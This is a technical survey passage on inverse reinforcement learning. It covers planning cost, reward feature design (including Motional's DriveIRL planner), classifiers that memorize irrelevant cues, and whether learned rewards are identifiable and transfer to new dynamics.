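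The best settings also depended on whether the demonstrations came from a human or a trained agent. Most studies use a trained agent because its demonstrations are free and unlimited. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, the classifier worked better with a smaller network, a lower learning rate, more regularization, and only the resulting states as input, without the human's actions. Two tasks are a small sample, but the finding casts some doubt on results from the many studies that use synthetic experts.

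Adversarial imitation is still usable. With nearly the same settings on all ten tasks, the agents performed well, and on the four easiest tasks they needed no regularization. But Orsini and colleagues could tell good settings from bad because they scored every agent with the simulator's own reward. Someone who turns to imitation because no reward exists can't do that, and has to judge each candidate setting some other way, for instance by watching the robot.

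### Practicing where the expert has been

The best answer to the argument that IRL requires too much planning is that much of the exploration is unnecessary, because the demonstrations already show which states are worth visiting. Classic IRL uses the demonstrations to evaluate the learner but not to guide planning.

Swamy and colleagues (2023) start the learner's practice runs in states taken from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step. It places the learner in states the expert reached at that step and finds a good action there. Then it moves one step earlier, finds a good action given what the learner will do afterwards, and repeats this until it reaches the first step. The number of trials per step grows roughly as $H^3|A|^2/\epsilon^2$ rather than $|A|^H$, where ε is the error the user will tolerate. With two actions ($|A| = 2$) and 50 steps ($H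 = 50$), $|A|^H$ is about 10¹⁵ and $H^3|A|^2$ is 500,000. The second figure must still be multiplied by 1/ε² and a logarithmic term, but the gap is still very large.

Practice also lets a learner allow for its own later mistakes, which cloning can't do. Swamy and colleagues imagine a track with three rows, where the goal is to stay out of the bottom row and the expert always keeps to the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. Cloning still copies the expert's first move, straight ahead. A learner that practices discovers the problem and moves to the top row first, so a slip only takes it back to the middle.

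A learner that has practiced only from the expert's states may do badly after it strays from them. In the worst case, its shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps, while classic IRL's grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The practical version of the method, FILTER, therefore starts some practice runs from the expert's states and others from the normal starting point. In four of five simulated environments, it found strong policies significantly faster than a much-improved GAIL. With 25 clean demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, so the researchers made those tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones to get a meaningful comparison.

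FILTER requires that someone can put the learner into any state the expert visited. Most simulators allow this, but it can be difficult in the physical world. The thesis gives the example of placing a humanoid robot halfway through a backflip.

Hybrid IRL, the proposal of Ren and colleagues, drops the requirement. It rests on the observation that the learner never needed the best policy for each guessed reward. It only has to do as well as the expert, on average over all the guesses. Write J for expected total reward, r for the true reward, and $\bar\pi$ for the mixture of the policies from N rounds of training. Then

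$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; \frac{\text{Reg}_\pi(N)}{N} + \frac{\text{Reg}_f(N)}{N}H$$

where $\text{Reg}_\pi$ adds up how far the learner fell short of the expert under each round's reward, and $\text{Reg}_f$ measures how much worse the chosen rewards were at telling the two apart than the best single choice in hindsight. The last term shrinks toward zero as training goes on. The optimal policy appears nowhere in the formula, so the learner can stay near the expert's behavior and skip the rest of the search.

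Ren and colleagues turned this into two algorithms. HyPE trains on a mixture of the learner's experience and the expert's. HyPER also learns a model of the environment and restarts the learner from expert states inside that model, so no one has to put a real robot into those states. On simulated walking robots, both reached the expert's level much sooner than the alternatives. HyPER did so within 150,000 steps of real interaction, while the other methods ran for a million. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, every earlier interactive method scored zero. HyPER matched and then beat cloning there, and to match it needed about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with real resets added.

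Without expert data mixed in, FILTER was among the methods that scored zero in the maze, although it had seemed to do very well there a year earlier. Ren and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the FILTER paper, disclose in a footnote that the earlier runs had mixed in expert data, which the FILTER paper never mentioned.

The guarantee for HyPE holds only under strong assumptions about how well its value network can represent the problem, and HyPER needs an environment it can model accurately. The walking experiments used 64 demonstrations from a trained agent, the kind of synthetic expert that Orsini and colleagues warn about. HyPER performed worse with only five demonstrations. The step counts also leave out the computation inside the learned model.

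Wu and Choudhury tried the simplest version of the idea. With a few extra lines of code, they added the expert's data to the inner loop and used the expert's next action to improve the learner's value estimates. Their learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.13 times faster than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on one simulated robot, 2.6 and 3.36 times faster on two others, and 18 times faster on a fourth, a one-legged hopper. Orsini and colleagues had tested the same four robots, among others, and found that replaying expert data helped very little. On the humanoid robot it clearly hurt performance, even at one expert sample for every 256 of the learner's. They suspected that the classifier scores situations it has memorized from the demonstrations too highly. The two groups used different base algorithms and different amounts of expert data, and either difference could explain the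 disagreement, but the 18-fold gain is not a reliable guide to what other implementations would achieve.

Later work described in Swamy's thesis moves much of the planning out of training. A robot arm uses a learned reward and a learned model of its surroundings to improve its next movement while it works, so it plans only for situations that arise. On delicate handling tasks with camera input, this beat policies cloned from five to ten times as much data.

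### From a loop to a sequence

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) goes further and removes the nesting. It begins with behavior cloning, in which a classifier learns the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of that probability is already a reward that explains the behavior perfectly.

The commuter example shows why. The classifier learns that the driver takes the ring road 73% of the time and the High Street 27%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by one point, just as the original rewards of −4 and −5 do. If we know that the ring road is worth −4, we can work out that the High Street is worth −5 without any planning.

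Over many steps, the logarithm mixes the reward for an action with the value of where it leads, and a second stage has to separate them. The user first supplies a normalization, such as "doing nothing is worth zero" or "the average reward in each state is zero". In general, this fixes the average reward g(s) of some reference mix of actions μ. The algorithm then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

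where s′ is the next state and μ supplies the next action a′. The reward is Q(s,a), minus the average of Q over μ in that state, plus g(s). Ordinary planning is hard because each step asks for the best next action, which depends on the answer. Here μ is fixed in advance, the equation is linear, and a handful of ordinary regressions can solve it.

On the grid, this stage would take about 8 million updates, the same as planning once. Planning with the finished reward would take another 8 million. The total of 16 million is 1/250 of the 4 billion updates in the nested loop. This order of work resembles learning from comparisons, where engineers fit a reward once and then train a policy on it.

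The method needs an expert who chooses as the maximum-entropy model assumes, with some chance of taking every action in every state. The recordings must also cover the states those actions lead to. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method of the same type, and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. The normalization has to come from outside the data, and a wrong one gives a wrong reward. Someone who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can skip the second stage, because log π ranks them just as well. The exact reward matters when the dynamics change or when a person wants to read it.

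Economists have known a version of this shortcut since 1993, when Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that the log-odds of people's choices reveal differences in the value of their options. So the nested loop was never strictly necessary, at least for problems with few actions. For robots, the remedies arrived in 2023 and later, after many roboticists had turned to other methods. Even with the most efficient of these remedies, a robot that has a reward for pouring water but no model of its arm and no simulator still has to learn to pour by trial and error, though only once.

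## Why did reward features need so much hand work?

Even with faster planning, people still have to choose a list of reward features before inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate how much an expert cares about each one. The classic methods learned only these weights, so they could not represent a preference about anything missing from the list. Neural networks later made the list unnecessary, but designers then had to stop the networks from relying on the wrong details.

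### The school on the way to the station

Classic inverse reinforcement learning treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng proved that a learner that matches the expert's total for each feature scores as well as the expert, whatever the weights are, but this guarantee covers only the features included in the sum.

Suppose a third route to the station, School Lane, takes the commuter past a primary school at drop-off time. The commuter dislikes this as much as six extra minutes of driving, and always takes the ring road.

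| Route | Minutes | Turns across traffic | Passes the school | Score on the two listed features | Commuter's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 8 | 0 | No | −4 | −4 |
| School Lane | 8 | 0 | Yes | −4 | −7 |

A learner that takes School Lane every morning matches the commuter's feature totals exactly and still loses three points a day. The maximum-entropy model would use the two routes equally often. Another thousand recorded drives wouldn't help, because the two routes have the same feature totals.

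If School Lane took only seven minutes, the commuter would seem to prefer the longer of two otherwise identical routes. The only way to fit that choice is to reward time on the road, and the planner would then look for slow routes in another town.

Abbeel and Ng allowed for missing features by writing the true reward as $w \cdot \phi(s) + \varepsilon(s)$, where ε is whatever the features leave out. They showed that the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest value of ε. This guarantee is useful if the features miss only small parts of the reward, but a designer can't use it to check whether they do.

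In principle, a separate feature for every state and action can represent any reward, but using more features requires more data. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with one feature for each of 64 regions. With a feature for every square, their formula for a sufficient number of demonstrations gives a number more than 400 times as large. In the same experiment, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it in advance which regions carried any reward. Google Maps can use separate reward parameters for individual roads because it has far more data.

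A weighted sum also can't express how features interact. A ten-meter gap to the car ahead is fine at walking pace and dangerous on a freeway, but a weighted sum of gap and speed gives the gap the same value at any speed. The designer has to add a feature that combines the two. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator didn't need one because the car's speed was fixed. They used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Those were enough to imitate five driving styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, although a person still picked the final policy by inspection.

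### Six kinds of feature on the Las Vegas Strip

Real traffic needs more. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner that the self-driving car company Motional tested on public roads. When engineers tune a planner's scoring function by hand, improving one behavior often spoils another. DriveIRL learns the scoring function and leaves the rest to hand-written code:

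1. A generator typically proposes 50 to 150 trajectories. Each follows the planned route at a constant acceleration, anywhere from a hard brake to a moderate speed-up, and curves back to the middle of the lane.
2. A safety filter discards risky trajectories. It assumes that the other vehicles brake hard, and checks whether the car could follow the trajectory for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay 1.5 meters from the vehicle ahead.
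3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the trajectories that remain, and the car follows the best one.

DriveIRL trains its network on the maximum-entropy model, summing Z over only the 150 trajectories that its hand-built generator proposes. Because the generator limits the sum to so few terms, DriveIRL needs no inner planning loop.

The network never sees a camera image. It receives six kinds of feature, which other code calculates from a detailed map, the tracked positions of other road users and simple predictions of where they will go. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed each kind in turn and tested the planner on 1,000 recorded scenarios:

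| Feature removed | What it measures | Collision score (lower is better) | Comfort score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.001 | 0.840 |
| Time to collision | Seconds until a predicted crash, up to four | 0.055 | 0.790 |
| Car ahead | Gap, both cars' speeds and the difference | 0.004 | 0.817 |
| Jerk | Most abrupt change in acceleration | 0.001 | 0.825 |
| Lateral acceleration | Strongest sideways acceleration | 0.005 | 0.821 |
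| Past coupling | The planned path joined to the last second of driving | 0.005 | 0.697 |
| Speed limit | Speed relative to the limit | 0.002 | 0.809 |

Without time to collision, the collision score rose from 0.001 to 0.055. If the score is the share of scenarios with a crash, that means roughly 55 crashes instead of one. The other collision scores differ by only a few scenarios, which is too little to rank the features. The large increase is surprising because the network still had the gap to the car ahead and both cars' speeds. For that car, time to collision is little more than the gap divided by the difference in speed, yet the network didn't learn an adequate substitute from hundreds of hours of driving.

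The data came from 182,032 recordings of a skilled driver in central Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, or about 556 hours in all. The team mainly wanted good adaptive cruise control, which means following traffic at a sensible speed and distance, so they left out recordings with lane changes. In about 90% of the remaining recordings, the car drove straight or stood still.

The best evidence of how much of the result was learned is a comparison with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard hand-written formula for following the car ahead. On 3,000 test scenarios, the formula had a collision score of 0.005, while the learned scorer had 0.003 on its own and 0.001 with the safety filter. The formula made about as much progress along the route and gave a more comfortable ride. The clearest gain from learning was that the car drove more like a person. Its average deviation from the human driver's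 path, including a penalty for pointing in a different direction, was 2.35, against 4.48 for the formula.

Even that gain depended partly on the hand-written parts. When Phan-Minh and colleagues let the network train toward possibly unsafe trajectories, the collision score rose to 0.036, so the safety checks matter during training as well as on the road. The generator also accounted for much of the humanlike driving. Over six seconds, the proposed trajectory closest to the human's path deviated from it by only 0.31 on average, while the trajectories the network chose deviated by 1.22. Scoring the same trajectories with hand-tuned weights would isolate what the network adds, but the published baselines don't include that test.

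On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behavior, and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones and bus stops. With the filter on, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the test rules required every takeover. Fewer than 20 miles is too little to establish a crash rate, but the traffic was heavy and included drivers cutting in. IRL spared the engineers the tuning they complained about, but they still had to decide what the car should take into account and which trajectories it could consider.

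### Rewards from raw inputs

One way to avoid choosing features is to let a neural network compute the reward from raw data. According to Osa and colleagues, researchers had done this by 2010. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do it within the maximum-entropy model. If g is the network's reward for each state and θ its parameters, the data tell the network to change in the direction

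$$(\mu_D - \mathbb{E}[\mu]) \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\mu_D$ is how often the expert visited each state, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$ is how often the current model predicts a visit. The reward should rise in states the expert visited more often than predicted, and backpropagation computes which parameters to change. With a single linear layer, this is the same as adjusting the weights in the older method.

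Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial worlds. In one, every square of a grid is red or blue. A square's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares in and around it are blue, and negative if exactly five are. A weighted sum of the nine colors can't express this rule. The network learned it accurately, even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random.

In a further test, the network received only the contents of each square as input and had to learn that the surroundings mattered. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of a network given the ideal features. The designers had helped by choosing filters that combine each square with its neighbors. The method also needed a regular grid and known dynamics, and it overfitted slightly more than the closest competing method when irrelevant features were added.

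With *Guided Cost Learning*, a PR2 robot also learned to pour water without hand-specified cost features. Designers still chose the network's structure and inputs. In *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024), for instance, they designed one block of the network to extract features from the input and a second to combine those features with separately supplied data on the vessel's motion to produce a map of rewards.

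Video games were a harder test. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, point out that an Atari game state has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a difficult simulated humanoid. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which could use the game score, already beat humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level on any of them.

One study started from adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL whose classifier contains a reward function, and gave it eight demonstrations from a trained agent. In Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks with a paddle, the study's improved version came close to the expert. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the basic version scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored some points, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more. Their agents had learned to accelerate and stay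 on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

The improvements took a lot of human judgment. Tucker and colleagues rescaled the reward to stop it drifting during training, and trained the classifier on both older and the latest samples of the learner's play. They also compressed each image before it reached the reward network. Standard compression sometimes made the ball in Pong almost disappear, so they designed a version that relies on simple games having few colors. They had in effect gone back to designing features, though for a whole class of games.

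*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which proposed learning from ranked demonstrations, describes these IRL methods as unsuccessful on Atari despite extensive tuning. This is a fair description of the Enduro result. The success on Catcher, which is not an Atari game, suggests that the approach could work when the images were simple enough.

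### When the classifier looks at the wrong thing

Tucker and colleagues also found that the classifier was memorizing its eight demonstrations. It too often classified new play by the same expert as the learner's. A larger training set reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can memorize details irrelevant to the task. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. A strengthened version of GAIL scored about 165 out of a possible 200, but the score fell to about 30 when they added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The classifier had memorized where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognize an expert's recording from those positions alone. When the researchers started the learner's practice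 runs from the same positions, its performance improved greatly.

Adversarial training makes this problem worse as the learner improves. Early in training, the learner's clumsy movements are easy to tell from an expert's, so the classifier can use them. Once the learner moves well, only irrelevant differences remain for the classifier to use, so the reward carries little information about the task.

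The remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten images of each recording, when neither the expert nor the learner has done much. Any difference between their opening images is probably irrelevant to the task, so training penalizes the classifier for telling them apart. With this change, the arm scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. That score also depended on random changes to the images, such as different brightness and cropping, and the arm scored only about 10 without them.

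Żołna and colleagues write that TRAIL neutralizes irrelevant cues automatically. Nobody has to list the cues, but someone still has to find images that differ only in irrelevant ways, and the researchers acknowledge that other tasks may need a different choice. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) analyzes the same weakness, notes that demonstrations often come from several sources pooled into one dataset, and proposes another constraint on the classifier.

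### Which of these problems cloning shares

Behavior cloning doesn't require a reward or a classifier, but people still have to choose the inputs and prepare the data. Phan-Minh and colleagues mention ChauffeurNet, a cloned driving policy that relied on extensive changes to its training data to cope with its own errors. DriveIRL made similar but milder changes to its data. Tucker and colleagues cite two separate evaluations in which cloning did poorly on most Atari games.

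The methods that replaced IRL on robot arms can also pick up irrelevant cues. *What Matters, When?* (2026) reviews work in which a cloned policy exploited irrelevant objects in the scene and vision-language-action models reacted to visual details unrelated to the task.

Cloning may be less exposed to this problem, though. In Żołna and colleagues' experiments, adding the extra blocks or changing the robot's appearance made little difference to the cloned policy. This is probably because a cloned policy learns to predict the expert's next action, and the position of a stray block is usually of little use for that. Any difference between recordings, however, can help an adversarial classifier predict who made them. Still, the cloned policy only partly solved the lifting task and failed at three harder ones, while TRAIL, which had the advantage of practice in the simulator, reached the expert's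 level on all four.

Cloning does avoid having to represent the expert's reasons. A cloned policy can copy the commuter's turn onto the ring road without any data about the school. In a new town it would be no better than the IRL planner at identifying which streets to avoid, but that matters little if practitioners can record demonstrations wherever the machine will work.

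## Do demonstrations determine a reward that works in new situations?

Even with the right reward features and a perfect record of what an expert would do in every situation, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't identify a single reward function, because many rewards lead to exactly the same behavior. Any of these rewards works equally well while the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, some still produce sensible behavior and others fail badly, and the demonstrations don't show which. This matters because the best argument for IRL over copying the expert was that a learned reward would transfer to new situations.

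### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert. So does a reward of one when the agent does what the expert would have done and zero otherwise, but maximizing that reward is an indirect way of cloning the expert. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

The maximum-entropy model, which assumes a near-optimal expert, rules out some of these rewards. Under this model, an expert with zero reward would act at random, so zero reward can't explain purposeful behavior. Doubling the reward would make the expert more consistent, so the doubled reward no longer fits the same behavior.

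The model doesn't rule out potential shaping, which adds two terms to the reward for each move from a state s to a next state s′:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Φ can assign any number to each state. Shaping adds Φ of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts Φ of the state it leaves. Over a long run these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL can't in general distinguish a reward from its shaped versions unless someone restricts the kinds of reward it may learn.

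### When a move stops working

Suppose an agent at A can reach a goal either by going right twice, through B, or by taking a detour straight from A. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(B) be 5, and Φ be 0 everywhere else.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Right, from B to the goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Detour, from A to the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
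| Right twice, discounted | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

Both rewards make going right worth 0.9 and the detour worth 0.5, so an expert who goes right fits both equally well.

Suppose a fault makes "right" at A leave the agent where it is. Under the original reward, going right now gives no reward, so the agent should take the detour. If the algorithm stores the shaped reward by state and action, going right at A still gives 4.5. The agent can collect this at every step without reaching B, where a deduction would have cancelled it. The discounted total is 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, so the agent never takes the detour.

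The shaping formula still gives the correct reward after the fault, since the reward for a move from A back to A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. But a reward stored by state and action is wrong after the fault, because it was calculated from the action's old destination. Including the next state helps only if the algorithm has learned the reward for a move from A to A, and the demonstrations contain no such move.

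### How much one environment reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what a near-optimal expert's behavior leaves open. Choose any number v(s) as the long-run value of each state. Under the maximum-entropy model, exactly one reward produces both those values and the expert's policy π:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

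On a grid of 10,000 squares with four moves from each, a reward function consists of 40,000 numbers. The probabilities of the four moves in a square add up to one, so the policy has only 30,000 independent numbers. Demonstrations therefore leave 10,000 degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined, however many the expert provides.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons between trajectories also leave the reward partly undetermined, even with unlimited data. They therefore examined whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the reward's intended use.

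*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the expert under the maximum-entropy model gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so any of them can be used to compare policies in that environment. Shaping changes the value of a given state by the same amount for every policy. Starting from B, for example, going right is worth 1 under the original reward and −4 under the shaped one, and the value of any other policy starting from B also falls by 5.

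The theorem holds for each state separately, so it also covers new starting positions where the expert's policy is known. An engineer who expects the dynamics to stay the same learns nothing more about the expert by looking for a better reward than the logarithm of a cloned policy.

### Demonstrations from a second environment

In the example, one recording made after the fault would be enough to reject the shaped reward, because the expert would usually take the detour and the shaped reward predicts the opposite. Cao and colleagues generalize this. If the same reward drives an expert in two environments, the formula above must give the same r in both. Equating the two expressions for r eliminates it and leaves only the state values as unknowns. On the grid, this gives 40,000 equations for 20,000 unknowns. If the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors, the equations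 determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments.

If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward. The remaining constant can also change which policy is best. Cao and colleagues mostly assume that the task never ends, so every policy collects the constant equally often. If reaching the goal ends the task, subtracting half a point from every move in the example makes going right worth −0.05 and the detour worth 0, which reverses the expert's preference.

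A deadline can substitute for a second environment. An expert with a fixed number of steps behaves differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes reveal the reward, provided the value of the final state is already known. When the outcome of every action is certain, the expert only needs to be able to stay in the starting state and have at least one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state. Learning how the policy changes from step to step requires many recorded attempts.

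Other researchers accept the ambiguity and work with the *feasible set*, which is all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that estimating this set is impractical when there are very many states, and proposes grading each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best policy under it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, with a stated limit on how imperfect each one is. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, but a constant reward always remains in it.

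Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call ambiguity the primary obstacle to using learned rewards for anything beyond imitation and reward design. They say most algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set instead. In the example, with the original and shaped rewards as the only candidates, this cautious planner would still go right at A almost every time after the fault, because staying at A loses at most 0.5 if the original reward is true, while taking the detour loses 44.5 if the shaped reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that for some problems even the smallest worst-case loss is unacceptable, and only more data can help.

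### New starting positions and new goals

Real demonstrations cover only a small part of the situations an agent can meet, so a learned reward can fail even when the dynamics stay the same. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave several IRL methods four demonstrations of a point moving to the center of a flat area, then used each learned reward to train new policies from starting positions absent from the demonstrations.

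Adversarial IRL, the relative of GAIL, learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths and peaked near the goal. Everywhere else the reward was uniformly low, so an agent away from the paths could not use it to tell which way to go. After 5 million steps of practice, the new policies ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for the method that Szot and colleagues proposed. With 15 million steps, the average for adversarial IRL fell to 0.08.

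BC-IRL, the proposed method, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy slightly using the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the expert's, and adjusts the reward so that the same update would have brought those actions closer to the expert's. The policy explores while it learns, so the reward also has to be informative away from the demonstrated paths.

Szot and colleagues also tested new goals. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a point that changed from one attempt to the next. The 100 demonstrations used points within a cube with sides of 20 centimeters, and the tests used larger cubes:

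| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL, reward | Adversarial IRL, reward | Behavior cloning, policy | GAIL, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

The 40-centimeter results are among the best evidence that rewards transfer, since even the older IRL method did much better than copying. At 55 centimeters the older method no longer did better. The comparison gives the rewards an advantage, however, because Szot and colleagues used them to train new policies on the test goals, while the cloned and GAIL policies got no further training. When they tested BC-IRL's own policy without further training, it succeeded 48% of the time on the largest cube. That suggests much of the gain to 76% came from the extra training, though such training requires a reward. The 76% is also an average of only three training runs,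 which varied widely.

All these goals involved the same task, reaching a given point. Demonstrations of reaching don't show how hard to press a cloth against a window, so a new kind of task would need new demonstrations. The problem is easier in route planning, because a driver's dislike of traffic probably changes little with the destination.

### New dynamics

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL specifically to separate a reward from its shaping. Their classifier estimates the probability that the expert, and not the learner, made a move:

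$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp f must equal π, and f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. Using all of f as the reward would therefore reward imitating the expert. Fu and colleagues split f into a shaping term, computed from a function h, and a part g that depends only on the current state. After training, they keep only g.

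They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the states are sufficiently connected. They also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, then a learned reward that gives the right behavior under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. These conditions exclude many problems. In the example, leaving A gives a reward of 0 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, and a reward that depends only on the state can't represent that difference. It also can't represent a penalty for using too much force, unless the state includes the force.

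In small random environments with 16 states, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and performed optimally after the dynamics changed. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

Fu and colleagues then tried two harder tests. In a small maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right around it afterwards. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. With the other methods, including direct imitation with GAIL, the agent tended to take the old path, which was now blocked. In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant newly trained on the altered body with the state-only reward turned around and crawled forward on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The GAIL policy scored −58.8,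 and an earlier IRL method that also retrained on the new body scored about −44, so retraining alone doesn't explain the difference.

However, an ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Fu and colleagues describe behavior under their rewards as optimal or near-optimal, which is hard to reconcile with less than half the achievable score. Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance in a test that involved no transfer. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9, compared with the expert's 1,811.2.

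### What later tests found

Several groups repeated these experiments. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separated changes to the agent's body from changes to its surroundings, and reported that a learned reward could help retrain the agent after either kind of change.

*f-IRL* (2020) reported less encouraging results. Its version of adversarial IRL reached at most 1% of the expert's score on three simulated robots and 19% on a fourth, "even after tremendous tuning". On the disabled ant, its new method scored 141.1 and a maximum-entropy method scored 145.5. The paper lists 130.3 for adversarial IRL and 315.5 for the true reward, the same figures Fu and colleagues had published, so those two results were probably not rerun. All three algorithms produced rewards that got the ant moving, but none reached half the true reward's score.

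The poor results for adversarial IRL may come from the choice of training algorithm. *f-IRL* replaced Fu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm with SAC, which reuses experience from older versions of the policy. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reusing this experience makes the learned reward less reliable. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh experience, and then training a new policy with SAC. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the different combinations on the maze and the ant. It also favored PPO followed by SAC, and concluded that rewards learned with SAC still depended partly on the dynamics.

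Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the method itself is sound even with very large numbers of states. They give a condition on the table of transition probabilities between states that makes the reward recoverable up to a constant. They show that a randomly generated table almost always meets this condition, and they reach similar results when they add some known obstacles. But in a random table almost any state can lead to any other, while a robot can only move to states close to its current one. The training algorithm is a plausible cause of some of the failures, but the result for random tables is weak evidence that a real robot's dynamics meet the condition.

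### Comparing rewards directly

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy with the true reward. This is slow, and a good score in one environment is weak evidence that the reward will work in another. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a method for comparing reward functions directly, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

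EPIC converts each reward to a standard form that removes any shaping, then measures how strongly the two results correlate across many possible moves. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so two rewards that differ only in scale, shift or shaping are at distance zero, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would score, even in environments not used to learn the reward.

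The method can do this partly because it also considers moves that never happen in the original environment. In the example, it could compare the values the two stored rewards assign to going right at A and staying there, 0 and 4.5, before any fault occurs. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward has no training data for such moves, so its values there may be inaccurate. EPIC also needs the true reward. Researchers can use it to see which IRL methods transfer well in simulation, but someone who has only demonstrations can't use it to check whether a particular reward is right.

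### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) apply the theory about multiple environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm chooses where the expert should demonstrate next from a set of environments with the same reward but different dynamics. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then looks for changes to the reward that the demonstrations so far don't rule out but that would alter the best policy in some environment, and selects the environment where it has the most left to learn.

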